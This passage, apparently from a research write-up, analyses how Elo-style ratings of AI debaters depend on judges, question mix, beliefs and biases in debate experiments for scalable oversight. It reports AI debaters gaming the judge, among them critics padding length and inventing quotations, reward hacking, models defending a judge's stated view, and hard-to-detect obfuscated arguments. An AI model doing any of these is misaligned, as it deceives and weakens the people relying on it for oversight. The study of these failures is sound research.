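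Training a model to win debates removes this reluctance to defend false answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended only on convincing the judge. Any part of the gap that comes from concessions would therefore probably disappear in a model trained by debate, which is how researchers intend to use debate.

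### What the judge already knows

If a judge leans towards the correct answer before the debate starts, the correct side begins with an advantage that doesn't come from either debater's persuasiveness. Without a debate, Khan and colleagues' main model judge picked the correct answer 48% of the time, so it had no such lean. Their human judges picked it 60% of the time, which is equivalent to a 70-point Elo gap.

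The head start can be much larger on tasks where the judge can see all the information. The table converts judge accuracies from Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, into the gaps that the rating model implies.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Implied gap | Accuracy after the debate | Implied gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 300 | 90.4% | 390 | +90 |
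| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 305 | 79.0% | 230 | −75 |
| People | 41.3% | −61 | 57.6% | 53 | +114 |

The debaters would appear to have a correct-side advantage of 230 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, although the debates seem to have made that judge less accurate. With people as judges, the advantage would be only 53 points, even though the debates moved them furthest towards the truth. An experimenter can learn little from the gap about what the debaters contributed unless they also know how the judge would have answered without the debate.

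This may partly explain why arguing for the truth was especially easy on tasks with no hidden text in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tournament. Their judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was more accurate on those tasks when it answered directly than when it read a debate between copies of itself. Much of the correct side's advantage there probably came from the judge's prior knowledge.

### Correct answers and believed answers

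The correct answer is also usually the one the debater believes. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues compared each assigned answer with the one the debater model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A correct-side rating therefore mostly measures how well a debater defends what it already thinks.

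Judges were less accurate on questions the debater itself got wrong than on those it got right. This could be because debaters argue better for what they believe or, more simply, because the questions a debater gets wrong are harder for everyone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) removed correctness from the comparison in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* by using questions with no answer key. They asked each debater 300 questions, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover, five times each and took its most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

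The four models, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were rated higher when arguing in line with their beliefs than when arguing against them. The table shows each model's aggregate rating and, for the sequential debates, the gap between its two split ratings.

| Debater | Aggregate rating, simultaneous | Aggregate rating, sequential | Belief-aligned advantage, sequential |
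|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | +111 | +108 | Relatively small |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +13 | +6 | Large |
| GPT-4o | −35 | −60 | Large |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 | −54 | Relatively small |

In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as GPT-o3 when each argued for its own belief. Nearly all of the 102 points between their aggregate ratings came from how badly Claude argued against its belief. The advantage from arguing for one's own belief also didn't grow with strength, since it was small for both the strongest debater and one of the two weakest. But four debaters are too few to establish a pattern, and in the simultaneous debates GPT-o3 also gained substantially from arguing for its belief.

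Carro and colleagues interpret the results as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but their second measurement makes this harder to accept. They had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief on a question, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the arguments against the model's belief, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison with people applies to language models.

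A simpler explanation is that Haiku was often voting for a stance, whoever defended it. Its verdicts on a question agreed 85.9% of the time in sequential debates, 84.5% in simultaneous debates and 77.7% in consultancy. Most models would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, so a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for Haiku's as well. If the debater's belief had always matched Haiku's preferred stance, the belief-aligned side would have won 84.5% of simultaneous debates, which is a rating gap of 295 points, even if both sides had argued equally well.

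The real overlap between the debaters' beliefs and the judge's was surely smaller than this, and belief may have had some effect. Carro and colleagues also describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. But the stance clearly mattered more than the debater, and worse arguments for a popular stance could beat better arguments for an unpopular one. Similarly, worse arguments for a correct answer can win when the judge already finds that answer plausible.

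### Averaging over unequal questions

The ratings pool all the questions in a tournament, although the correct side may have a large advantage on some and none on others. Suppose the correct side wins 90% of self-play debates on half of the questions and 50% on the rest. The pooled win rate is 70%, which implies a gap of 147 points. But the gap is 382 points on the first half and zero on the second, an average of 191.

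| Debater | Win rate on half the questions | Win rate on the rest | Gap from the pooled win rate | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90% | 50% | 147 | 191 |
| Uniform | 70% | 70% | 147 | 147 |
| Mixed, with 100 points more on every question | 94% | 64% | 231 | 291 |

When the correct side has the advantage or breaks even on every question, the pooled gap is too small, because a win rate cannot go above 100% and a very large advantage on an easy question therefore adds little to the average. If the incorrect side has the advantage on some questions, the pooled gap can be too small or too large.

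Pooling also understates improvements. In the table, a debater that gains 100 points of advantage on every question gains only 84 in the pooled figure. Two debaters with the same pooled gap can also differ a lot, as the mixed and uniform debaters do. Arguing for the correct answer helps the mixed debater greatly on half of the questions and not at all on the other half, so "honesty wins" describes its results poorly.

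The pooled gap is still the right number for predicting judge accuracy on a similar mix of questions, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on a different mix. Filters like Khan and colleagues' narrow the range of questions. This limits the problem within their tournament but makes their gap less informative about questions the filters would have removed.

### Today's debaters and optimal play

The case for debate depends on what happens when both debaters play as well as possible, and a rating gap among existing models may be weak evidence of that. The main reason for concern comes from *Debate update* (2020), in which Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this "obfuscated argument" problem.

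For example, suppose a dishonest debater presents a calculation with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be confident that the result is false because it got a different answer by another method. But if the debate requires it to challenge a single step, a guess has a 1% chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge sees an argument that survived a challenge. Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that a strong debater will find the flaw in a false argument, but here the flaw is too hard to find.

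QuALITY debates have almost no room for such an argument, because a debater's whole case is at most 450 words and the opponent can check every claim against the story. The gap could be large in these debates and still be small or negative in debates about long proofs or large programs.

The best reply is that the gap in Khan and colleagues' tournament also grew as debaters became more persuasive, which is some evidence that stronger debaters will also do better when arguing for the correct answer. They call this evidence weak, which seems about right, because their method of making debaters stronger could reveal only some kinds of dishonest argument.

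Best-of-N sampling is unlikely to find rare arguments. If a model uses a deceptive strategy in one of every 1,000 drafts, 16 drafts have a 1.6% chance of including it. Khan and colleagues also found that drafts varied more in persuasiveness on the incorrect side than on the correct side. They suggest that sampling helps mainly by discarding the poor drafts, which is far from a search for the most persuasive lie possible.

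Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments put more pressure on the debaters, and the results are mixed. When the critic's word limit was 150 or lower, the judge stayed able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer than it did without a critic. When the researchers prompted the generator to give wrong answers, training overrode the prompt, and the generator became about as accurate as one that hadn't been given the prompt. They suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win, which is what the case for debate predicts.

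Without a word limit, however, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them.

They also trained a critic with the correct labels, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. It learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately in a separate test. So knowing the truth did not make it easy to persuade the judge. The trend in Khan and colleagues' ratings is therefore reasonable evidence about short debates with checkable evidence, but much weaker evidence about long arguments in which errors are hard to find.

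### Designs that would isolate honesty

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study recommends repeating its experiments with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest. If the rating gap stayed the same, concessions and half-hearted lying could not be its main source. An easier check is to count concessions and report the ratings with and without the debates that contain them, although removing those debates also removes the questions on which the wrong answer is hardest to defend.

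An experimenter can also record which answer each debater believes and give the debater four separate ratings, according to whether the answer it defends is correct and whether it believes that answer. The informative questions are the ones the debater gets wrong, because on these it argues insincerely for the correct answer and sincerely for the incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks had 128 questions each, and the percentages above imply that their debater was wrong on about 185 of the 1,152. That is enough for a rough comparison if the experimenter also accounts for those questions being harder.

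Letting debaters choose their side is a less reliable way to identify what they believe than measuring their beliefs beforehand. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. Without the description, models rarely argued against their own beliefs. An experimenter who treats the chosen side as the believed one should therefore tell the debaters nothing about the judge.

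The rating model can also include a term for each question:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = (Eᵢᶜ − Eⱼᴵ) / 174 + δ_q

Here P is the probability that debater *i*, defending the correct answer to question *q*, beats debater *j*. The term δ_q is positive if the correct answer to that question is unusually easy to defend. Khan and colleagues' tournament has enough data to estimate δ_q, since its 40 matches produced 80 debates on each question. The incorrect side would win no debates on some questions, which would make the estimate of δ_q infinite. The experimenter can avoid this by assuming that the question terms follow a normal distribution.

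Question terms would correct the distortion from pooling and make it easier to tell reliably whether stronger debaters have larger advantages. They would not measure the overall size of the advantage, because adding the equivalent of 50 points to every question term and subtracting 50 from every correct-side rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. The match results therefore cannot distinguish an advantage that all debaters share from questions that favour the correct answer. The judge's verdicts on the same questions without a debate would provide a baseline for telling the two apart.

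## How ratings depend on the judge

The win rate ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) depends on the judge J as well as the two debaters, so ratings fitted to these win rates also depend on the judge. A rating of 141 means that a debater persuades a particular judge more often than the anchor does. A different judge can change the gaps between debaters' ratings, and sometimes their order, even if the debates are identical.

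Changing a judge's prompt, training or number of votes makes it a new judge, and ratings from the old one may not carry over. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 percentage points by taking the majority of several verdicts, and by about 6 points by adding a few already-judged debates to its prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from human debates. It became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 when trained to output only the correct answer, but got worse when trained to imitate human judges' written reasoning. Arnesen and colleagues cite work by George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) as early evidence that a GPT-3.5 judge can supervise GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions.

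### The same debates with three judges

Khan and colleagues ran their tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. They found that stronger judges spread the ratings over a wider range. Over the 40 matches, the published win rates were on average 9.4 percentage points away from 50% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 7.5 with Claude 2.1 and 5.1 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table converts the five most lopsided matches to Elo gaps.

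| Match, winner first | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques against GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft | 323 | 227 | 151 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and 8 critiques against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-2 | 274 | 197 | 156 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 | 262 | 188 | 144 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 against GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft | 214 | 171 | 102 |
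| Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and 8 critiques against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 | 168 | 102 | 68 |

In these matches, a 100-point rating gap between two debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as judge shrinks to about 71 points with Claude 2.1 and 50 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Tournaments with different judges can therefore produce very different gaps for the same pair.

Khan and colleagues attribute the wider range to strong judges telling good arguments apart more easily. GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the best-of-N drafts, so the debaters had in effect optimised for its preferences, which could widen its range. But draft selection doesn't explain why Claude 2.1 spread the ratings more than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, since neither had selected any drafts. The real difference in sensitivity is probably larger than the table shows, because aggregate gaps shrink as judge accuracy rises and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate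 of the three.

The debaters' order changed less between judges than the gaps in their ratings did. As a judge, Claude 2.1 picked the same winner as GPT-4-Turbo in 38 of the 40 matches, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 34. All three judges put the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions of GPT-4-Turbo in the top three places, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters with eight drafts or fewer in the bottom four. The middle of the ranking changed more. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and eight critiques ranked eighth, fifth and fourth with the same judges, respectively.

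Khan and colleagues think that Claude 2.1's best-of-N debaters dropped because a different model judged the drafts that GPT-4-Turbo had picked. A related experiment supports this. When GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, selected the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting self-play debates less accurately, and accuracy rose less clearly with rating. The comparison is rough because the researchers reused the old ratings for debaters whose drafts had changed. Their two main findings, that debaters were more persuasive on the correct side and that accuracy rose with debater rating, held for all three judges.

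### People as judges

A full set of human ratings would have been far too expensive. The 40 matches took 46,560 verdicts, while Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in the whole project. People also remember stories, so the human experiments could use only one question per story, which left 200 questions.

Khan and colleagues ran a smaller check instead. People gave 519 judgements on 32 questions, judging debates and consultancies by Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which model judges rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, which they rated −60. The human judges did about equally well with these two debaters, and worse than with GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which model judges rated 141. Khan and colleagues point out that the 139-point gap between the two weaker debaters is more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and infer that people would rate the debaters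 differently from model judges.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would rate Claude 2.1 above GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the model judges did, because the two never debated each other in front of people. It measured how accurately people judged debates in which each model argued against itself. That accuracy depends on a debater's advantage when arguing for the correct answer, not on its aggregate rating. If Claude 2.1 were 139 points better on both sides, people would be equally accurate with the two debaters, but Claude 2.1 would still win most debates between them. A direct match would be a better test. If people rated the debaters as the model judges did, Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of verdicts, and roughly 100 independent verdicts would be enough to distinguish that from 50%.

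There are reasons to expect human and model judges to rate debaters differently. Of the 16 human judges who filled in Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, so a debater that finds the right passage may do better with people than its model-judged rating suggests. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to language models because developers mostly tune them to answer questions directly. They suggest fine-tuning models to judge debates and comparing them with people.

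### Judges that the debaters did not train against

Dependence on the judge is a bigger problem when a debater is trained against one judge, because the debater may learn whatever happens to work on that judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters against a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, partly because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultant had been trained to persuade it. They also had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same checkpoints. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

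The transcripts suggest why. The trained debater quoted more of the story than before, and quotes should persuade most judges. The trained consultant quoted about 70% less, though this drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes such strategies less effective because the judge sees them next to a better-supported argument.

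The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the order of the checkpoints stays the same when the judge changes. Like the correlation with TrueSkill, it is weaker evidence about the sizes of the gaps between their ratings. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, in which skill mostly increased with time. A mixed field of debaters, like the one in Khan and colleagues' tournament, where the middle places changed, is a harder test. OpenAI made both judges, so the result is little evidence that the ratings would hold with human judges or another company's models.

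### Length, position and family resemblance

Khan and colleagues measured how argument length affects ratings in a six-player Swiss tournament. The players were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each told to write at three lengths (100, 200 and 300 words), and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Ratings rose with length. The researchers treat this as a bias, but some of the increase may be deserved, because a debater with 300 words can show the judge more of the story. Padding the short arguments without adding evidence would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

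Debaters in the main tournament were asked for 100 words, and drafts outside the range of 70 to 150 were rejected. This reduces the effect of length on the judges but doesn't remove it. GPT-4-Turbo usually kept close to the target, while Claude 2.1's drafts varied more and were sometimes 70 words over. Debaters using critique-and-refinement also tended to write longer arguments within the limits. The two weaker judges ranked GPT-4-Turbo's critique versions higher than GPT-4-Turbo did as a judge, possibly because they are more sensitive to length, though nobody has tested this.

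Position bias narrows the gaps between ratings even when a tournament swaps the debaters' order, because the swap splits position-based verdicts evenly between them. Suppose a debater would win 80% of verdicts from an unbiased judge, a gap of 241 points. If the judge instead decides 30% of debates by position alone, the win rate falls to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%, and the gap falls to 156. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias of Khan and colleagues' judges, which probably explains part of the narrow range of ratings its verdicts produced. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was similar to that of people.

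The judge's confidence does not reliably show which verdicts would reverse if the answers were swapped. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be unsure in debates where this happened. It was less confident in them on average, but in about a quarter it was still more than 98% confident. A study in which the judge reads each debate once and wins are scored by its confidence would count many of these as decisive.

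Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges prefer arguments by their own model family, and their win rates are consistent with that. In the six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo won an average of 52.7% of verdicts when it was also the judge and 55.2% when Claude 2.1 was. The closest thing to a counterexample is the match between GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 and Claude 2.1 with one draft, where GPT-3.5-Turbo won 52.7% of verdicts when it was also the judge, 49.7% when Claude 2.1 was, and 42.3% when GPT-4-Turbo was.

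On tasks without a hidden text, however, judges may favour themselves or related models. In a small test on grade-school mathematics, with seven debaters and four judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with its larger relative, Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Judges may be recognising their family's style, but related models also tend to make similar mistakes, so one may accept another's flawed solution. An experimenter can reduce this bias by using judges from several families, and can check for it by testing whether a debater's rating changes when its relatives' verdicts are left out.

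### What the judge believes beforehand

The judges in these tournaments are older models, but Carro and colleagues used newer ones for their 2026 debates about little-known technologies. Reading the debates raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 92.9% to 96.0%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracies after the debates imply a correct-side advantage of 550 Elo points with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and −17 with Gemma 3 4B.

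Carro and colleagues also changed the beliefs of a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed it to hold either a true or a false general view of each topic, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew, and then asked it about a specific claim that followed from that view.

| General view given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | Implied correct-side advantage after the debate |
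|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 461 |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | −422 |

Changing one sentence in the judge's instructions moves the implied advantage by almost 900 points, with the same debater and the same arguments. On average, the debates pushed the judge further towards the view it already had. Other models responded differently. Among judges with the false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

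The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions. A person who sincerely held a false belief might behave differently.

A judge committed to a stance also pushes the aggregate ratings closer together. With Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies after the debates, two debaters 100 points apart would look only 25 to 30 points apart. Carro and colleagues' earlier tournament on moral dilemmas probably had the same problem, since the judge often seemed to vote for a stance.

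### Rating with several judges

The most transparent approach is to give every debate to every judge and fit a separate set of ratings for each judge. The experimenter can then compare the order of the debaters and the gaps between their ratings across judges, but not the absolute ratings.

Pooling the judges' verdicts gives each debater a single rating. The ratings of 141, 79 and −60 pool verdicts from three model judges. But a pooled rating can hide disagreement between judges. If one judge sides with debater A over debater B 70% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, the pooled win rate is 50%, so the debaters look equal even though each judge favors a different one.

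Pooling causes a different problem when the judges read different matches, as they must when each person judges only a few debates. Suppose a sensitive judge would rate A 200 points above B, and B 200 points above C. If that judge reads only the A–B debates, and a judge half as sensitive reads the B–C debates, the pooled fit puts A 200 points above B but B only 100 above C.

A model that gives each judge its own sensitivity can correct for this:

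ln [P / (1 − P)] = sₖ (βᵢ − βⱼ)

P is the probability that judge *k* sides with debater *i* over debater *j*, and the β values are the debaters' ratings in logits. A judge with sensitivity sₖ = 0 decides at random, and one with a larger sₖ picks the higher-rated debater more often. Doubling every sensitivity and halving every rating would change no prediction, so the experimenter sets one judge's sensitivity to 1. With GPT-4-Turbo at 1, the five lopsided matches above put Claude 2.1 at about 0.7 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at about 0.5.

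Fitting the model takes little more work than fitting ordinary ratings. The first step holds the judges' sensitivities fixed and estimates the ratings with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, multiplying the rating differences by each judge's sensitivity. The second step holds those ratings fixed and estimates each sensitivity separately, which is a fit with one unknown. Repeating the two steps increases the likelihood until it levels off. For 20 debaters and three judges, the model has 21 free parameters, compared with 57 for three separate sets of ratings.

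The model assumes that all judges agree on the order of the debaters, because a positive sensitivity can stretch a gap but never reverse it. The changes in the middle of Khan and colleagues' ranking suggest that this is only approximately true. A further term for each combination of debater and judge allows reversals:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = sₖ (βᵢ − βⱼ) + uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ

Here uᵢₖ is how much better debater *i* does with judge *k* than its general rating predicts. The experimenter assumes that these terms follow a normal distribution around zero, which keeps their estimates small unless the data clearly support larger values. If their spread is small compared with the differences between ratings, it makes sense to call a debater persuasive without naming the judge.

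The log-odds that judge *k* picks debater *i* over debater *j* can include terms for the judge's known biases. The position bias πₖ is added when *i* goes first and subtracted when *j* does. In the term λₖ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ), ℓ is the length of a debater's arguments and λₖ is the judge's preference for length. If each debater always writes the same amount, one judge's verdicts aren't enough to separate that preference from the debaters' skill, so the experimenter has to vary the length of each debater's arguments.

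Another option is to treat a panel's majority verdict as the verdict of one judge, then compute ratings from those verdicts. This changes the scale. If three independent judges each side with a debater 60% of the time, their majority does so 64.8% of the time, and the debater's Elo lead grows from 70 points to 106 with no change in the debaters. The increase would be smaller if the judges were copies of one model, because their verdicts would be far from independent.

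A panel reduces random errors, but it keeps any bias its members share. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from enlarging panels of model judges from three to seven. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate before answering, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With a mixture of models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. With human judges, a vote weighted by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

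### The judge as a player

The judge can also have a rating of its own. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat a debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by picking the correct answer. Each model has one rating as a judge and another as a debater. If Gₖ is the rating of judge *k* and Hᵢ is the rating of debater *i*, then

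judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((Hᵢ − Gₖ)/400))

The study used 13 models as both debaters and judges, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. Debates lasted three rounds, with the debaters speaking in turn. The researchers fitted the ratings by maximum likelihood and plotted them against general ability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. On TruthfulQA, judge ratings rose with general ability, while debater ratings stayed flat. Results were similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, the logic task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat.

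Each contest here pairs one judge with one debater model, which implies that the model argues both sides. The model's rating therefore measures how hard it is for a judge to find the truth when that model supplies all the arguments, not how persuasive the model is. Under the split-rating model, Gₖ − Hᵢ is the debater's correct-side advantage with that judge. If stronger debaters make the truth easier to find, as they did in Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters' ratings in this system should fall as their ability rises.

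The flat line is less encouraging than it looks, because it means that better debaters did not help the judge, even on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues found a strong upward trend. Engels and colleagues call it promising because a capable judge might stay effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. Twenty questions per dataset are too few to settle the disagreement, and the flat line is plotted against the debaters' general ability, not their persuasiveness.

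The rise in judge ratings is also ambiguous, because a more capable judge is more likely to know the answer to a TruthfulQA question without any debate. A judge rating fitted only to verdicts after debates reflects both what the judge already knew and how well it used the arguments, so it needs a no-debate baseline, as the correct-side advantage does.

Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debater's general rating is 400 points above the judge's, compared with 50% for a judge that guesses. They extrapolated this figure from their fitted lines, because the strongest and weakest of the 13 models were only 274 points apart.

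## When debaters do not fit a single scale

A rating can mislead even with one judge and any number of debates, because some sets of results don't fit any model that gives each debater a single number.

### Transitivity and additivity

A set of results is transitive if, whenever A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A also beats C more than half the time. Additivity is a stronger condition, which fixes the size of A's advantage over C:

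ln [P_AC / (1 − P_AC)] = ln [P_AB / (1 − P_AB)] + ln [P_BC / (1 − P_BC)]

The Elo formula implies additivity, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. Transitivity is a weaker condition, requiring only that A beat C more than 50% of the time. Ratings can therefore fail because the results are transitive but not additive, or because they are not transitive at all.

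The worse failure is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Each debater wins half of its debates, so the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. More debates would only confirm the equal ratings.

Results can also be transitive without being additive, and then the ratings can put debaters in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player examples in which the first player beats both others by a small margin and the second beats the third by a large one. If the first player wins 55% of its debates against each of the others, and the second wins 95% against the third, then over 100 debates per pair the first wins 110, the second 140 and the third 50. The maximum-likelihood ratings put the second player 77 points above the first and predict that the first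 wins 39% of their debates, although it wins 55%.

### Why debate might break the pattern

Differences in debating style could produce a cycle. For example, debater A might attack quotations taken out of context, B might use many quotations, and C might tell a simple story with few quotations. A could then beat B by exposing its weak quotations, B could beat C by presenting more evidence, and C could beat A by giving it little to attack.

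This requires rebuttals to affect the judge's verdict, and there is some evidence that they have little effect on model judges. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a debater for one-turn debates, in which neither side can answer the other, and found the judge as accurate as in two-turn debates. If a verdict depends mainly on how convincing each speech is on its own, one number per debater may be nearly enough. Cycles of style are therefore more likely with judges that follow the argument closely, as judges in debate are meant to do.

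Pooling different kinds of question can create a cycle even when debaters give no rebuttals. Suppose a tournament has equal numbers of questions about plot, motive and tone, and the debater who is better at each kind of question always wins on it.

| Question type | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A | B | C |
| Motive | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose debaters A, B and C argue equally often about plot, tone and motive, and the stronger debater on each type of question always wins. From strongest to weakest, the order is A, B, C on plot, C, A, B on tone, and B, C, A on motive. Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of their debates, so no single scale can represent the results. Pooling several tasks, as Kenton and colleagues did in their tournaments, can produce this kind of cycle, and so can pooling judges with different tastes.

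A debater that is strong on one side and weak on the other causes a milder problem. If the split-rating model holds, the debater with the higher midpoint is always favored in a side-swapped match, so side differences alone can't produce a cycle. But they break additivity and can produce Bertrand and colleagues' misordering. Suppose a debater is rated 200 points higher on the correct side than on the incorrect side. One improved version, X, gains 210 points on the correct side and 10 on the incorrect side. Another, Y, gains 200 on the incorrect side only. X beats Y 51.1% of the time and also beats the original, but Y beats the original more often and wins more debates in total, so Y gets the higher aggregate rating.

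### Testing the fit

The simplest test compares the observed win rate of each pair with the one the ratings predict. Large differences are a warning, but some difference is inevitable, so the experimenter needs to know how much chance would produce. Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic adds up the differences in suitable units:

X² = Σ *n* (ω − ω̂)² / [ω̂ (1 − ω̂)]

Here *n* is the number of independent verdicts in a match, ω is the observed win rate and ω̂ is the predicted win rate. If the model is right, X² should be close to the number of matches minus the number of free ratings. With three matches and two free ratings, that difference is 1, and chance pushes X² above 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the 60% cycle with 100 debates per pair, each match contributes 4, so X² is 12. A 53% cycle with the same number of debates would give an X² of only about 1, and it would take about 360 debates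 per pair to reach 3.84.

The statistic measures how badly the ratings fail but not in what way. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate the results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. It proves that Elo ratings can reproduce the win rates exactly if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero.

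This method rates each player by averaging its log-odds of winning against every player, counting zero against itself. Subtracting the difference between two players' ratings from their log-odds leaves the cyclic part. The table applies this to three debaters, with log-odds converted to Elo points. A beats B in 75% of debates, B beats C in 75%, and A beats C in 60%.

| Match | Win rate | Gap | Ratings part | Cyclic part |
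|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | +191 | +87 | +104 |
| B against C | 75% | +191 | +87 | +104 |
| C against A | 40% | −70 | −174 | +104 |

If debater A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 60%, their ratings are 87, 0 and −87. The cyclic part adds 104 points to each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A, and accounts for 41% of the sum of the squared gaps between debaters. If A instead beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 75%, the ratings are the same, but the cyclic part is only 17 points per step and accounts for 2% of the sum.

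Chance errors can make the cyclic part larger than zero even when debaters don't beat each other in a cycle. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part of a full round-robin among *m* players has (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 dimensions. With 20 debaters that is 171 of 190, leaving 19 for the ratings. If every match has the same amount of random error, 90% of that error ends up in the cyclic part, so an experimenter has to compare the size of that part with what noise alone would produce.

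Bertrand and colleagues' chess data shows the same effect. They took games between strong players on the website Lichess and fitted a model that allows cycles. The fit was fully transitive only when they restricted the data to pairs with more than about 80 games. Games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which experts expect cycles, looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 games per pair.

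### The tests on published debates

Khan and colleagues published the win rates of all 40 matches in their tournament, so these tests can be applied to real debaters. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the results contain no cycles. Swapping the top two of the 20 debaters in the published ranking makes it agree with the winner of every match.

In nine sets of three debaters, each debater faced the other two. The table predicts the third win rate in each set from the first two, assuming additivity. "Bo" stands for best-of-N sampling, and "c" for the number of critiques.

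| A | B | C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C, predicted | A beats C, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
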